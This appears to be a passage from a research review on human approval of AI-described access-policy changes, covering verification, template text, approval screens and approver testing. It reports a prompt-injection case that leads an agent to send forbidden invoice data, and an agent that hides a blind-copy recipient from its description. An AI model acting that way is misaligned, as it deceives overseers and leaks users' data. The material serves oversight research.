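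Their results also show that a check can pass a faulty policy because it has too few test cases. The team translated an airline's rules five times, and each version agreed with the judge on every recorded decision. In new conversations, however, the versions completed between 67% and 100% of the tasks. Seven of the eight failures were valid cancellations that the policy blocked. Under the airline's rules, the customer's reason for cancelling matters only when they are cancelling under travel insurance, but the faulty versions could require an accepted reason, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message, for every cancellation.

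The recorded conversations contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had labelled all three as violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels just as well. The blind reading did not prevent the error either. It examines one rule at a time, while Palumbo and colleagues trace the failures to how the translated policy combined the conditions for cancelling. A solver that compares whole policies would not depend on which cases came up in the conversations.

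The obvious remedy is to check the description with a different model. Handschuh and colleagues require a different model or at least a different prompt. The Texas study offers some support. When GPT-5.2 had to find the faulty step in its own translations, it picked the first step in 83% of attempts on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. When Claude looked for the faulty step and GPT-5.2 did everything else, final agreement rose from 82.7% to 90.7% on traffic rules and from 78.9% to 94.7% on wildlife rules. Much of GPT-5.2's problem came from a prompt that told it to examine the steps in order, so a better prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

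However, Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In their data, Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepted 98.7% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Much of this agreement is warranted because most of those translations were correct, but a second judge that almost always agrees with the first will remove few of its errors. A solver does not share the writing model's tendency to make the same mistakes, which is a good reason to use it for the comparison wherever the rule language allows.

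### Framing passes both comparisons

Both comparisons can catch an unsound or incomplete description, but neither can detect whether a faithful one biases the approver towards approval. The reassuring and warning descriptions of the hospital's change state the same 12 newly allowed requests. A model that correctly rebuilt the policy from either description would produce the same rule, so the solver would find no difference. A read-back check would extract the same facts from both.

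A judge that compares texts might notice the difference in tone, but its designers have good reason to make it ignore tone. Amster and colleagues reduced false alarms by listing changes in form that don't affect meaning and asking only whether two texts express the same guarantee. A judge with similar instructions for policy descriptions would treat "brings export rights into line" and "will be able to export patient records" as equivalent. As it got better at ignoring harmless differences in wording, it would become less likely to report slanted wording.

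The reasons given for a change are a separate problem, because a blind account of the rules would not include a phrase like "To speed up patient transfers". A strict judge would flag that phrase as unsupported, as it would every other legitimate reason, while a lenient judge that passed it would also pass "this closes a security gap" when no gap exists.

A designer could also ask the judge to compare tone, but the blind account is not a neutral standard. If both models tend to make changes sound routine, their texts will match in tone as well as content, and the judge will find no difference.

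## Can the text be generated so that it cannot misstate the rule?

A second model that checks finished text catches many wrong descriptions but misses some. A designer can also limit what the first model may write. The strictest option uses no model, and software produces every word by fixed rules. A looser option lets the model choose or connect pieces of text that software supplies. The loosest option lets the model write freely while software checks that certain words appear.

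### Template text

Template text needs a grammar, which has a phrase for each way of combining conditions, and a vocabulary, which has a phrase for each name in the policy. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, describes Informath, a system that does this for mathematics. It turns formal statements into textbook-style English, French, German or Swedish. Some of its basic phrases would suit access rules too:

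| Formal construct | Phrase | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| `and A B` | A and B | the role is contractor and the ward is A |
| `or A B` | A or B | the role is nurse or the role is doctor |
| `if A B` | if A then B | if the role is contractor, then the ward is A |
| `not A` | it is not the case that A | it is not the case that the action is export |

To translate `and A B`, the software translates A and B separately and then joins the results with "and". Each part can have parts of its own, so a few phrases cover a statement of any depth. The vocabulary supplies the words for individual terms, such as "#1 divides #2" for the formal name `Div`, where #1 and #2 stand for the two arguments.

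The deny rule in the hospital's new policy would go through similar steps:

1. The software splits the rule into a decision (deny), a role (contractor), an action (any), a ward (any) and an exception (ward = A).
2. It looks up the pattern for a deny rule, "*role* may not take *action* in *ward*", and the pattern for an exception, "unless *condition*".
3. It fills the gaps from the vocabulary.
4. It adjusts the grammar, for example by choosing between "is" and "are".

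The result is "Contractors may not take any action in any ward, unless the ward is A."

Literal output soon becomes repetitive, so Informath also merges sentences. For example, it shortens "x is even or x is odd" to "x is even or odd", which means the same. It often produces thousands of wordings of one statement and ranks them, penalizing length, complexity and ambiguity.

The idea is much older than language models. A controlled natural language is an ordinary language with restrictions on its words, grammar or meanings. *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015) describes 100 that are based on English, the earliest from 1930. One of them, Attempto Controlled English, can be translated automatically and unambiguously into formal logic. *Attempto* (Schwitter and Fuchs) presents it as a "textual view" of formal specifications. Other controlled languages are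 less precise. For example, SBVR Structured English, which is for business rules, can be ambiguous when a sentence contains both "and" and "or".

*Specifying and Verbalising Answer Set Programs in Controlled Natural Language* (Schwitter, 2018) uses one grammar to turn controlled English into logical rules and the rules back into English. If nobody edits the rules before they are turned back, the new text always means the same as the original. With a grammar like this, software could parse a description back into a rule and compare that rule with the real one, without a second model.

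### How exact text can still mislead

Template text depends on a correct vocabulary. If someone maps the hospital's `export` action to "view", every description of an export will be wrong, and a solver won't detect the error because the formal rule is correct. But a vocabulary is much easier to check than a model's output. The hospital has three roles, two actions and five wards, so a person has to check ten names and a few sentence patterns. These cover all 2³⁰ (more than a billion) possible policies on the 30 requests. Ranta makes a similar argument for letting a model draft the vocabulary, since people can then check a limited list instead of unlimited model text.

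*A Web-Based Tool for Analysing Normative Documents in English* (2017) presents software that translates formal models of contracts into controlled English. Its dictionary has over 64,000 entries, but the software produces no text if a contract contains a term outside the dictionary. Access policies are full of local names for groups and systems, so this could happen often. The failure is inconvenient but fairly safe, because a missing description is easier to notice than a wrong one.

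Gordon and Matskevich (2023), in *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications*, translate in the other direction, from English into logic. Their software produces a certificate that shows how it interpreted each word. They reject machine learning for the translation, partly because nobody can precisely correct how a trained model interprets one word. With a vocabulary, someone can correct the entry for `export` once, and every later description will use the right word.

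English can also be ambiguous when every phrase in it is correct. Suppose the generated text is "Contractors may not export records, unless the ward is A and the record is not psychiatric, unless the patient has consented." When a patient in ward B has consented, a contractor may export the record if consent lifts the whole ban, but not if it lifts only the restriction on psychiatric records. A grammar can avoid this ambiguity by putting each exception on its own indented line, but a reader still has to keep track of which exception cancels which.

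Readers also disagree about much shorter sentences. When Ranta asked people what "every number is not even" means, some said that no number is even, and others that not all are. "Every contractor is not allowed in ward B" is ambiguous in the same way. Informath avoids such sentences, but Ranta says the output of earlier systems tends to become hard to read as statements grow more complex. Kuhn's survey similarly finds that individual sentences in Attempto read naturally but longer texts do not.

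*How to Evaluate Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2009) reports a small experiment on how well people understand Attempto. Fifteen people with no expertise in formal knowledge representation judged 40 sentences as true or false of simple diagrams. They were right 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors came from a few constructions, such as "nothing but presents", which people tended to think implies at least one present. A policy description could mislead in the same way. "Contractors can open nothing but ward A records" is formally true even if they can open no records, but many approvers would assume they can open those in ward A.

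Template text must also be generated from the rule the machine will enforce. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, software uses a fixed template to write each rule, including any condition, as an English sentence. But the engine in the paper's tests cannot check conditions, so the ordinary version of the policy grants 98 of its 715 permissions (13.7%) more widely than intended. A sentence such as "Students can register before registration closes" could match the stored rule exactly while the engine let students register at any time. The paper recommends a stricter version that withholds these permissions and leaves the application to check the conditions.

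### Describing the rule or its effect

A grammar applied to the hospital's two new rules would produce this text:

> Everyone may take any action in any ward. Contractors may not take any action in any ward, unless the ward is A.

This states the rules exactly, but the approver still has to work out what will change. People in the capture-the-flag experiment did not do measurably better at that kind of task when the rules were in English.

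Software can instead apply the grammar to the computed effect, which here is a list of 12 newly allowed requests. Twelve nearly identical sentences would be tedious, so it first puts the requests into groups. In each group, every combination of the listed roles, actions and wards is newly allowed:

```
{nurse, doctor} × {export} × {A, B, C, D, E}:   2 × 1 × 5 = 10
{contractor} × {read, export} × {A}:            1 × 2 × 1 =  2
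```

Each group becomes one sentence. Before printing them, the software can expand the groups again and confirm that they contain exactly the 12 requests.

There is often more than one exact grouping, however. The software could also use these three:

```
{nurse, doctor, contractor} × {export} × {A}:   3 × 1 × 1 = 3
{nurse, doctor} × {export} × {B, C, D, E}:      2 × 1 × 4 = 8
{contractor} × {read} × {A}:                    1 × 1 × 1 = 1
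```

The text would then open with "Everyone can now export records from ward A", which is true but makes the change look smaller than it is. Template text can therefore also mislead by how it frames a change. A model could choose the clearest grouping, and software could reject any grouping that didn't match the change's effect. Ranta suggests something similar for Informath, where a language model could safely rank the wordings because all of them are already known to be correct.

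A description of a policy's effect can also omit something that a description of the rule includes. The hospital's new policy allows any role, not just the three that exist today. If the hospital later adds a "volunteer" role, volunteers will be able to read and export every record. The list of 12 requests does not show this, but the sentence "Everyone may take any action in any ward" does. An approver may therefore need a sentence about the rule as well as a description of its immediate effect.

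Computing the effect doesn't always make the text short, either. The hospital's change can be broken down by role, action and ward, but the exact pattern for the musician's shared files would be as unreadable in English as it is in formal notation.

### Letting the model choose or connect the text

Handschuh and colleagues describe a design in which the model selects passages instead of writing them. Software splits a source into numbered passages and sends them to the model with a question. The model returns only numbers, and the software shows the matching passages word for word, rejecting any number that isn't on the list. In their example, an applicant asks which documents a master's degree requires, and the model cannot invent a requirement because the software shows only text from the source.

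The model can still pick the wrong passage or leave one out. Handschuh and colleagues call this "a fault of relevance, not of truth", which is reasonable when the model is answering a question. But an approver may overlook a change if a passage is missing. Suppose the hospital's software numbers three sentences, one about nurses and doctors, one about contractors, and one stating that nobody loses access. A model that returned only the second number would hide 10 of the 12 changes. The software could prevent this by requiring the model to return every number exactly once, so that it decided only the order.

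In a related design called slot filling, the model writes the words around a gap and software inserts the value. Handschuh and colleagues use the example of an application fee of CHF 250. The model's input identifies the fee but omits the amount. The software rejects the model's text if it contains a digit, so the model cannot add its own number in digits beside the real one. The check would still miss a number written in words, such as "two hundred".

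The words around a slot can also be false. "Nurses and doctors can no longer export records from wards A to E" has the right roles, action and wards but reverses the change. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) reports the same limitation in a system that puts references to data fields in its text, where the text around an accurate reference can still be wrong. It would be safer for the slot to hold a whole statement, including "can now export", so that the model writes only the transitions.

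A placeholder protects a value from alteration, but the model can leave the placeholder out. Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization*, tested placeholders in customer-support replies. Their software replaced details such as names and order numbers before the model wrote, and restored them afterwards. The finished replies contained more of the verified details than replies written without placeholders, but the share was still modest. For a policy description, software could count the placeholders and reject any text with one missing.

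The most striking figures for slot filling come from a hackathon entry that wrote civil-protection alerts. An eight-billion-parameter model filled slots that software had built, with the official name of the hazard locked. The official term and all the facts appeared verbatim in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98% and 71%. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers from result files in the hackathon submissions and did not rerun the tests.

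The 55% of free translations that failed the test for exact wording were not necessarily false, because an accurate synonym would also fail. The model could see the facts and software checked them afterwards, which is a weaker safeguard than hiding the values from the model. Even so, the smaller model with slots kept the required wording far more often than the larger model without them.

### Free text with required words

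In the loosest design, the rules determine the decision, the model puts it into a friendly sentence, and software accepts the sentence only if it contains the decision word. Handschuh and colleagues use a simple search that ignores capitalization. If an applicant is successful, the software searches for "admitted", so a sentence that wrongly says "not admitted" would also pass this check.

| Real decision and required words | Model's reply | Result of the check |
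|---|---|---|
| admitted | "You are admitted." | passes, correctly |
| admitted | "You are not admitted." | passes, wrongly |
| not admitted | "You are admitted." | fails, correctly |
| not admitted | "You have not been admitted." | fails, wrongly |

The check catches a false acceptance but misses a false rejection. It can also refuse a correct reply that has another word between "not" and "admitted". Searching for whole words would not help, because "admitted" is a whole word in both replies. "Allowed" and "not allowed" would cause the same problem for access rules.

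Handschuh and colleagues recommend that the model also give its decision in a separate field, which software can compare exactly with the real decision. This catches a model that gets the decision wrong, but the model could still fill in the field correctly and contradict it in the sentence.

A longer list of required words doesn't solve the problem either. For the hospital's change, software could require "nurses", "doctors", "contractors", "read", "export", "five wards" and "ward A". The following text contains all of them:

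> Nurses and doctors can export records from all five wards, as before. Contractors can now read and export records in ward A. Nobody loses any access.

The words "as before" hide 10 of the 12 changes. A read-back check, which extracts the facts from the finished text, has a better chance of catching this.

### The ward change in three versions

Software with no model could write this from the computed effect:

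> Nurses and doctors gain permission to export records in wards A, B, C, D and E. Contractors gain permission to read and export records in ward A. Nobody loses permission.

With slots, the model might write the plain words below, and software would insert the words in bold:

> Under this change, **nurses and doctors** will be able to **export** records from **wards A, B, C, D and E**. **Contractors** will be able to **read and export** records from **ward A**. **Nobody** will lose access.

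A model writing freely, with the same required words as before, might produce this:

> Nurses and doctors can now export the records they could already read, in all five wards. Contractors get access for the first time, but only to read and export records in ward A. Nobody loses any access.

| Version | Words | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 30 | all 12 changes; exact if the vocabulary is right | clear but stiff |
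| Slots | 36 | all 12 changes; the model could have written "will not be able to" | clear but slightly wordy |
| Free text | 37 | all 12 changes, plus one unsupported claim | most natural; links new rights to old ones |

The claim "for the first time" is unsupported. The old policy shows that contractors have no access today, but not whether they had any two years ago. The phrase is easy to overlook because it sounds like a normal description of new access. The word check would also pass it.

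### When is a model worth the risk?

A model adds little for a change this small. The template version is the shortest and covers every change, and an approver should have no trouble reading it. Handschuh and colleagues prefer fixed templates when the audience and the wording are known in advance. A template also produces the same text every time for the same change, so an auditor can reproduce exactly what an approver read.

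The case for using a model is stronger when a policy has hundreds of roles and conditions. Template text might then list 40 job titles where a person would write "clinical staff", and an approver who doesn't finish reading the text won't be informed by it, even if it is exact. A model can group the titles even if no rule groups them. It can also explain an unfamiliar condition or point out that a new right extends an old one.

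But the same freedom lets the model name the wrong group. If "clinical staff" normally includes physiotherapists and the change doesn't affect them, a description that says "clinical staff" overstates the rule's scope. The alert figures don't settle the question, because they measure whether certain words were kept, not whether anyone understood the alerts.

One compromise is to use the model before any approver is involved. *TempLM* (2022) distils a language model into a set of templates, partly because models can make surprising errors with unfamiliar names. Someone could check templates like these before the system used them. A model could also suggest group names for the vocabulary. Once a person had defined "clinical staff" as exactly nurses and doctors, software could use the phrase when a change affected both roles in the same way and print the separate names otherwise.

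## What should the approval screen show, and how can it be tested?

On 21 February 2025, authorised signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but actually gave attackers control of one of the exchange's wallets, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*. The thieves took about $1.5 billion, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), or $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. No language model wrote the text on the signers' screens. The wallet required at least three approvals, but this did not prevent the theft because the signers all relied on the same false display.

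Many AI products now depend on the same kind of approval screen. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use in April 2026 relied on people to approve individual actions, even though frequent prompts wear people out.

### Showing the combined consequence

An action can look harmless on an approval screen because the harm comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks for permission to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

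Policy changes can build up in the same way. Suppose the hospital's board has decided that no outside company may take copies of patient records. In March, the hospital lets contractors read records in ward A. In June, someone proposes that everyone who can read a record may also export it. The proposal does not mention contractors, but it would let them take copies. Software that compares the complete policies before and after the June change would list the contractors' exports, but the approver would still have to remember the board's decision.

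Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for such screens. The last column applies them to policies.

| Principle | In the invoice example | For a policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the person's restriction | quote "summary totals only" as the user wrote it | quote the organisation's own limits |
| Bind to the exact action | name the tool, file and recipient from a trusted record | identify the version that will take effect |
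| State the combined consequence | say that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor | show the effect of the complete policy |
| Keep each claim checkable | link to the recorded steps and show gaps as gaps | link each line to example requests and rules |

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, states the consequence but doesn't label it a violation. The reviewer has to compare it with the restriction.

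The team tested the ledger on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each person used one of four screens, and the last two contained the same facts.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log of earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
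| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the facts. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first screen and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Compared with the log, the ledger may therefore have made no difference to these decisions. The team did not register its analysis in advance and describes it as exploratory.

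Even with the ledger, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of steps, where people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The small loss of safe approvals would matter more in ordinary work, where most requests are safe. If 10 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people approved requests at the same rates, those using the ledger would approve about two unsafe requests, compared with three for those using the log. They would also refuse about 140 safe requests, compared with 124. Real approvers would probably refuse far fewer safe requests, but they might also get used to clicking "approve" and miss more unsafe ones.

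In the user study, every stated consequence was correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitor that supplies these statements to find out whether software could produce correct ones. It detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised false alerts on five of 120 safe actions. When the monitor could block actions, two small language models carried out forbidden actions in six and seven of 120 runs, down from 52 and 58 without blocking. Each model completed four fewer safe tasks out of 120.

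The monitor needed the user's restriction as much as people did. Without it, the monitor detected 37.5% of multi-step violations, down from 86.2%, and its false alerts tripled. This is a reason to record policy limits, such as the board's decision, where both software and approvers can use them.

### Which words come from the rule?

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a design called trusted rendering. Code that the agent cannot alter builds the approval card directly from the action that will run. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box, labelled as untrusted.

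In their example, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent also blind-copies another address and leaves that out of its otherwise accurate description of the email. An approval card written by the agent would show nothing wrong, but a card built from the email itself names both recipients in its title.

The design also prevents an action's content from disguising the action. The card shows values exactly as the system will use them, makes invisible characters visible, and shortens very long values with a warning and a button to expand them. Names the agent chose appear in a separate area, so they cannot be mistaken for the card's official labels.

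Two different actions must never produce the same card. For policy changes, this rule would exclude a screen that shows only "more permissive", because those words would fit both the hospital's 12 newly allowed requests and a change that allowed one. Kodathala and colleagues tested the design with simulated approvers and language models, so their results don't show how many errors people would catch with it.

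For the hospital, trusted rendering means that the screen describes the computed effect in template text and shows any model-written prose in a separate box. The prose needs its own box because names and comments inside a rule may come from outsiders and can influence the model that describes the rule.

The tool in *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) shows users each proposed rule both as a sentence and in exact formal notation. People use it to explore formal arguments, such as a court case about who owned a baseball. A user describes a new rule in English, and a model proposes a formal version. Software rejects proposals with structural faults, such as a reference to a rule that doesn't exist, and gives up after three failed attempts. A proposal that passes takes effect only if the user applies it. A second model can add notes about possible mismatches, but it cannot block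 the rule.

Fixed templates produce the sentences, but the model writes the wording for any new term, so a sentence could be wrong even when the formal rule is valid. A trained reader could catch this by checking the formal notation, but many hospital managers could not read it.

ABDA-NL also lists the conclusions that would change when a user switches an existing assumption on or off, and the user can still cancel after seeing the list. For a new rule, it recalculates the conclusions only after the user applies the rule. That is reasonable in a tool for exploring arguments, where the user can reset everything. An approver needs to see the list before any change takes effect, because the hospital cannot take back records that someone has exported.

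### Binding an approval to one version

A correct screen doesn't protect against someone editing the policy after the approver has read it. Software can prevent this by tying the approval to a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the policy's exact text. Changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly write another policy with the same code.

Kodathala and colleagues use this method for agents' actions. For a policy, it would work as follows:

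1. The software stores the proposed policy in a standard format and calculates its fingerprint.
2. It builds the approval screen from that stored copy.
3. The approver's own device signs the fingerprint, together with a random number that the software uses only once.
4. Before the policy takes effect, the software calculates the fingerprint again. If it has changed, the approval is void and the approver has to review the new version.
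5. The approval works once and expires after a set time.

Remote payments in Europe already work in a similar way. Kodathala and colleagues cite rules that require the approval code to be linked to the payment's amount and recipient. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

A policy approval should cover both the old and new versions, because the effect of the change depends on both. Suppose the approver reviews the hospital's change on Monday. On Tuesday, a colleague stops doctors from reading records in ward E during a privacy investigation. The proposed policy is unchanged, but it would now allow 13 new requests instead of 12, because it would also restore the doctors' access to ward E. If the fingerprint covered both versions, the colleague's edit would void Monday's approval. ABDA-NL has a simpler safeguard of this kind, which checks the version before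 saving so that one browser tab cannot silently overwrite changes made in another.

The fingerprint also needs to cover definitions outside the rules, such as which rooms belong to ward A. But if it covered every staff list, each new nurse would void all pending approvals. A sensible compromise would be to include the definitions of roles and wards but not the names of the people in each role. Merging two wards would then void the approval, but ordinary hiring would not.

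Binding cannot prove what the approver saw. The device signs the fingerprint but doesn't display the policy, so an approver misled by a false screen can still produce a valid signature. The Bybit signers approved the same request that took effect, so binding alone would not have helped them. The screen has to show the version the device will sign.

### A screen for the ward change

These principles could produce the following screen for the hospital's change. The version numbers and the board's decision are invented.

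```
PATIENT RECORDS POLICY: replace version 18 with version 19

THE HOSPITAL'S OWN LIMIT (quoted from the board's decision)
  "No outside company may take copies of patient records."

EFFECT (computed from both complete policies)
  12 requests newly allowed, 0 newly refused
  Nurses and doctors gain: export, wards A, B, C, D and E    10
  Contractors gain:        read and export, ward A            2
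  Any role added later:    read and export, all wards

EXAMPLE REQUESTS                          now        after
  Nurse exports a ward C record           refused    allowed
  Contractor exports a ward A record      refused    allowed
  Contractor reads a ward B record        refused    refused

COMMENT WRITTEN BY A LANGUAGE MODEL (may be wrong)
  Nurses and doctors can already read these records, so only
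  exporting is new for them. Contractors have no access today.

REASON GIVEN BY DR PATEL'S TEAM (not checked)
  "This will speed up patient transfers."

[Show rules]  [Ask Dr Patel]  [Reject]  [Approve version 19]
```

The computed effect comes first, so the approver sees all 12 changes before reading anything a model wrote. The model only has to explain how the new rights relate to the old ones, which the list doesn't show, rather than write the whole description. If its comment omits a change, that change still appears in the list above.

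The examples include one request that is still refused, because a case just outside a new right may help people see where that right ends. Software should choose the examples and their order by a fixed rule, such as the largest group first. Otherwise, the proposer or the model could put the least alarming request at the top.

The screen also shows a possible conflict between the board's decision and the contractors' exports, without labeling it a violation. The hospital may regard contractors as its own staff or as an outside company. A solver cannot determine which, but an approver can decide or ask the board.

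The screen shows the proposer's reason separately, under the team's name. The reason doesn't explain why contractors need to export anything, but the approver can now ask Dr Patel.

A larger policy would need more grouping and a way to open the full list. If the solver timed out, the screen would have to show "effect unknown". The user study of PolicySummarizer supports showing people a computed effect, and Hossain and colleagues' study supports giving them the restriction and the exact details, but the full combination is untested.

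### Planting wrong descriptions

The most direct test is to give approvers some descriptions that disagree with the rule and count how many they catch. Hossain and colleagues call for a study of this kind, with summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete. For policy changes, it could run like this:

1. The testers collect realistic policy changes and compute the effect of each one.
2. They write two descriptions of each change, one faithful and one with a single known error.
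3. They give each approver a random mix, so that nobody sees both descriptions of the same change.
4. Approvers decide on each change and state what they think it will do.
5. The testers count the wrong descriptions that approvers missed and the faithful ones that they rejected.

The fourth step matters because someone might reject a change for an unrelated reason. For example, an approver might object to giving contractors any access without noticing that a sentence about nurses is missing. The test also needs the faithful descriptions, because without them a person who rejects everything would appear to catch every error.

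The planted errors should include lost exceptions, widened scope, reversed direction, omitted changes and invented changes. Some should be mistakes that models actually made, because deliberate edits can be too easy to spot, as many were in the claimcheck test.

On a screen that also shows the computed effect, testers need to record both whether the approver notices an error in the model's comment and whether the approver makes the right decision. An approver who misses the error may still decide correctly from the effect shown above the comment, which is much less serious than approving a change because of the comment. Testers could also plant errors in the effect itself, for example by labelling exports as "view". Approvers have the least reason to doubt the part of the screen marked "computed", and Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could make people rely on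 it too much.

### How many planted errors are enough?

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If approvers miss a share *m* of wrong descriptions, the chance that they catch all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 10%, they would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a 5% chance:

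```
upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (roughly 3/n)
```

If none of 30 planted errors is missed, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. Lowering that upper bound to about 1% takes 300 planted errors with none missed. Even one or two misses raise the bound considerably.

| Errors missed | Upper bound after 30 | Upper bound after 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.1% |

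These bounds apply to all the errors together. If the 30 errors were split evenly among the five kinds, a perfect score on the six lost exceptions would leave an upper bound of 39% for that kind. To get a bound of 1% for every kind, an organisation would need 300 errors of each.

The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent, which they are not when the same person makes many of them. A careless approver tends to miss several errors, and a confusing policy tends to mislead several people. If each approver judges *k* descriptions and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, a standard adjustment is:

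```
effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

Suppose 10 approvers each judge 30 wrong descriptions, and *r* is 0.1. The 300 decisions are then equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the bound after a perfect score rises from 1% to about 4%. Having 100 approvers judge three each would be better.

Comparing two screens takes even more decisions than testing one. Hossain and colleagues had 120 unsafe decisions per screen. A study would need about 460 independent decisions per screen to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference as large as the one they saw between the log and the ledger.

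### Realism, consent and cost

People look harder for errors when half of the items are wrong, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, than when almost none are. A realistic test would therefore make errors rare, but it would take longer. If each review takes five minutes, approvers need 50 hours (600 reviews) to encounter 300 errors when half of the descriptions are wrong, and 500 hours (6,000 reviews) when one in 20 is.

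Testing during ordinary work avoids most of that cost but takes a long time. A hospital that approved ten real changes a week and planted one error after every 19 of them would need more than a year to plant 30 errors and about 11 years to plant 300. A software maker could pool results from many customers and finish much sooner, but the average could hide a hospital where approvers read almost nothing.

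A laboratory test with many errors for participants to find can show which of two screens works better. Occasional tests at work can show whether people are still reading, which a laboratory test cannot, because its participants know they are there to read.

When approvers are tested during real work, the software must stop any approval of a planted item before it reaches the rule engine, so that the live policy doesn't change. The approver should then see immediately what was wrong. These tests should put errors only in the model's comment, because a false entry under "computed" could teach approvers to distrust the most reliable part of the screen.

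Consent is also harder to arrange at work. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers gave informed consent and answered anonymously, but an employer knows who made each decision and could use a missed error against the approver. A fair employer would tell staff in advance that tests occur, without saying when, and would agree with them on who sees individual results. Staff who expect tests may read more carefully, which makes the results a poor guide to approvers elsewhere but benefits the organisation for as long as the tests continue.

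### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

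A misleading description would make it hard for an approver to interpret the output correctly. But Article 14 doesn't require a description to state every change, require an approval to be bound to one version, or limit how many errors an overseer may miss. The payment rules are more exact about binding, but they apply only to payments.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate verification is stricter than the process at Bybit, where several people approved what the same false display showed them.

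Many policy tools will fall outside these rules. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the law's Annex III, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I. A model that helps a benefits office change its eligibility rules is therefore more likely to be high-risk than one that describes access rules for a company's files, but the classification depends on what the whole system is for.

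The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

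Technical standards could eventually give developers more definite guidance. A system that meets the official standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.
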